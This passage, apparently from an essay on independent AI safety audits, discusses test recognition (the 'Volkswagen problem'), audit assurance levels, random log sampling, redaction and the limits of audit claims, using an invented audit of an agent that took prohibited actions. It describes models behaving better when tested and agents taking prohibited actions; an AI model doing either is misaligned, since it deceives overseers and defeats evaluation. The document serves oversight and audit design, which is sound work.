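If a model can recognise tests, some claims about it are weakened more than others. In the invented audit, the finding that the agent has taken at least 33 prohibited actions holds whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. The estimate that it takes such actions in 1.7 to 4.3 percent of tasks is weaker evidence about customers' use. A claim that the rate in real use is below a limit is weakened most if the model behaves better in tests. For some tasks nobody can construct a realistic version outside a test, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would then call the claim undetermined. Their protocol for such audits, TRACE, produces a claim with stated restrictions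 instead of a score.

Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the need to make safety evaluations deception-proof the "Volkswagen problem", after the cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending it. An honest developer's evaluations therefore also need to be checked for this.

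### How much access the proposals would give

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit can justify. They consider their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Records available | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several model versions; some internal information | Most of the company's statements |
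| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs; safety cases; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs and any internal process | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks |

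They recommend the first level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

The hypothetical audit would need at least the second level, because an auditor who can only use the model has no access to the developer's own transcripts. It would also need random sampling of logs, which Brundage and colleagues list only among the safeguards for the highest levels. Random sampling seems necessary at a lower level, because an auditor at the second level assumes that her samples are representative and has no basis for that assumption if the company chooses them. Once she has the logs, drawing 100 run numbers at random from a complete list takes almost no effort, so an audit at the second level ought to include it.

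They also propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without a good reason, which resembles the financial standards for missing documents. They want separate auditors to be able to reproduce an audit, so auditors would have to keep traceable records of their own work. EPA's copying errors at WIPP are a good reason to require such records.

Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that advocates independent audits of leading AI companies. Several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already carry out such assessments. They know the work well but would benefit from more demand for it.

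Existing standards mostly cover evaluators, not records. AEF-1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, prohibits payment that depends on the result, and lets evaluators choose their own methods. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still be unable to trace a number to the transcript it came from.

A later paper, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), comes closer to traceability. It argues that readers can't trace an aggregate claim to its evidence, and proposes a common record that combines information about the test, the run and the model. The researchers based the design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 10 people, then applied it to 101,843 published results for 5,816 models. Each card indicates how reproducible and well documented a result is, where it came from and whether readers can compare it with others. This would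 help an auditor choose which results to question, much as a parameter database does, but a card compiled from published information can't contain a transcript that the developer has kept private.

Kirgis and colleagues want standard formats for transcripts. Several tools record or search logs, including Inspect, Inspect Scout, Docent and Apollo's Revealer, and an auditor may have to convert data between them. Conversion is a known source of errors, as the mistyped 80 in the sorption example showed. Mohl and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing only benchmarks that already ran in Inspect. An auditor can't choose the developer's software, so a common format would save her time and remove one source of mistakes.

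### Speed, secrets and false precision

The invented audit is fairly quick, though developers can object that such an audit is too slow for a model they may replace within weeks. Checking the 350 transcripts at 20 minutes each takes about 117 hours, or three working weeks for one person and a few days for a team of five. Checking the other links and waiting for records would take longer. For later models, the auditor could check only what had changed, as EPA did with WIPP's parameters in 2010. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest reviewing new releases when they happen, and slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year. They want a certificate to lapse when the conditions behind it change.

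This answer is only partly satisfactory, because a scorer that worked for one model may fail for the next. GPT-5.4 was a useful scanner until Mohl and colleagues applied it to conversations between an agent and a simulated customer, a format absent from the development set, where it wrongly flagged the customer's messages as leaked information. The auditor therefore has to measure the scorer's misses again for each major release, and a developer that releases a model before this is done should say so in the system card.

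A more practical difficulty is that transcripts may reveal trade secrets, customers' data, test answers or instructions for a cyberattack. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Brundage and colleagues point to arrangements used in company takeovers, in which a small team reads confidential documents in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The auditor in the invented example wouldn't need to publish any transcripts, because her findings are counts.

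Redaction can still prevent an auditor from tracing a value to its source. Suppose the developer withholds 10 of the 100 randomly chosen runs and the auditor finds 2 misses in the other 90. The miss rate is 2.2 percent if she leaves out the withheld runs and 12 percent if she counts them all as misses. She should report both figures, because the developer may have withheld the runs for good reasons or because of what they contain.

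Kirgis and colleagues defend reading logs against critics who say better tests would make it unnecessary. They argue that designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. They also consider the worry that AI judges would themselves need checking, and reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps. That is plausible, but people still have to measure what a judge misses, because the scanner that found only 17 percent of the broken tools was also looking for a specific flaw.

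The objection about false precision is the hardest to answer. A complete trail of records makes a number look authoritative, and readers may then put too much trust in the argument that uses it. The hypothetical audit can establish what happened in 2,000 runs, but not whether the list of prohibited actions covers the dangerous ones or whether 0.5 percent was a sensible limit. A developer could choose an easy test because it expects the audit to go very well.

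Auditors can reduce this risk by publishing a restricted claim together with the numbers. In the invented case, it might read: "The agent took at least 33 prohibited actions in 2,000 test runs, which exceeds the developer's limit. We can't rule out a total of 86. We did not test whether it behaves the same way for customers, and we did not assess the limit." This is harder to quote than 0.15 percent, and a company might well prefer an auditor who leaves out the qualifications. That is one reason Brundage and colleagues want standard audit terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
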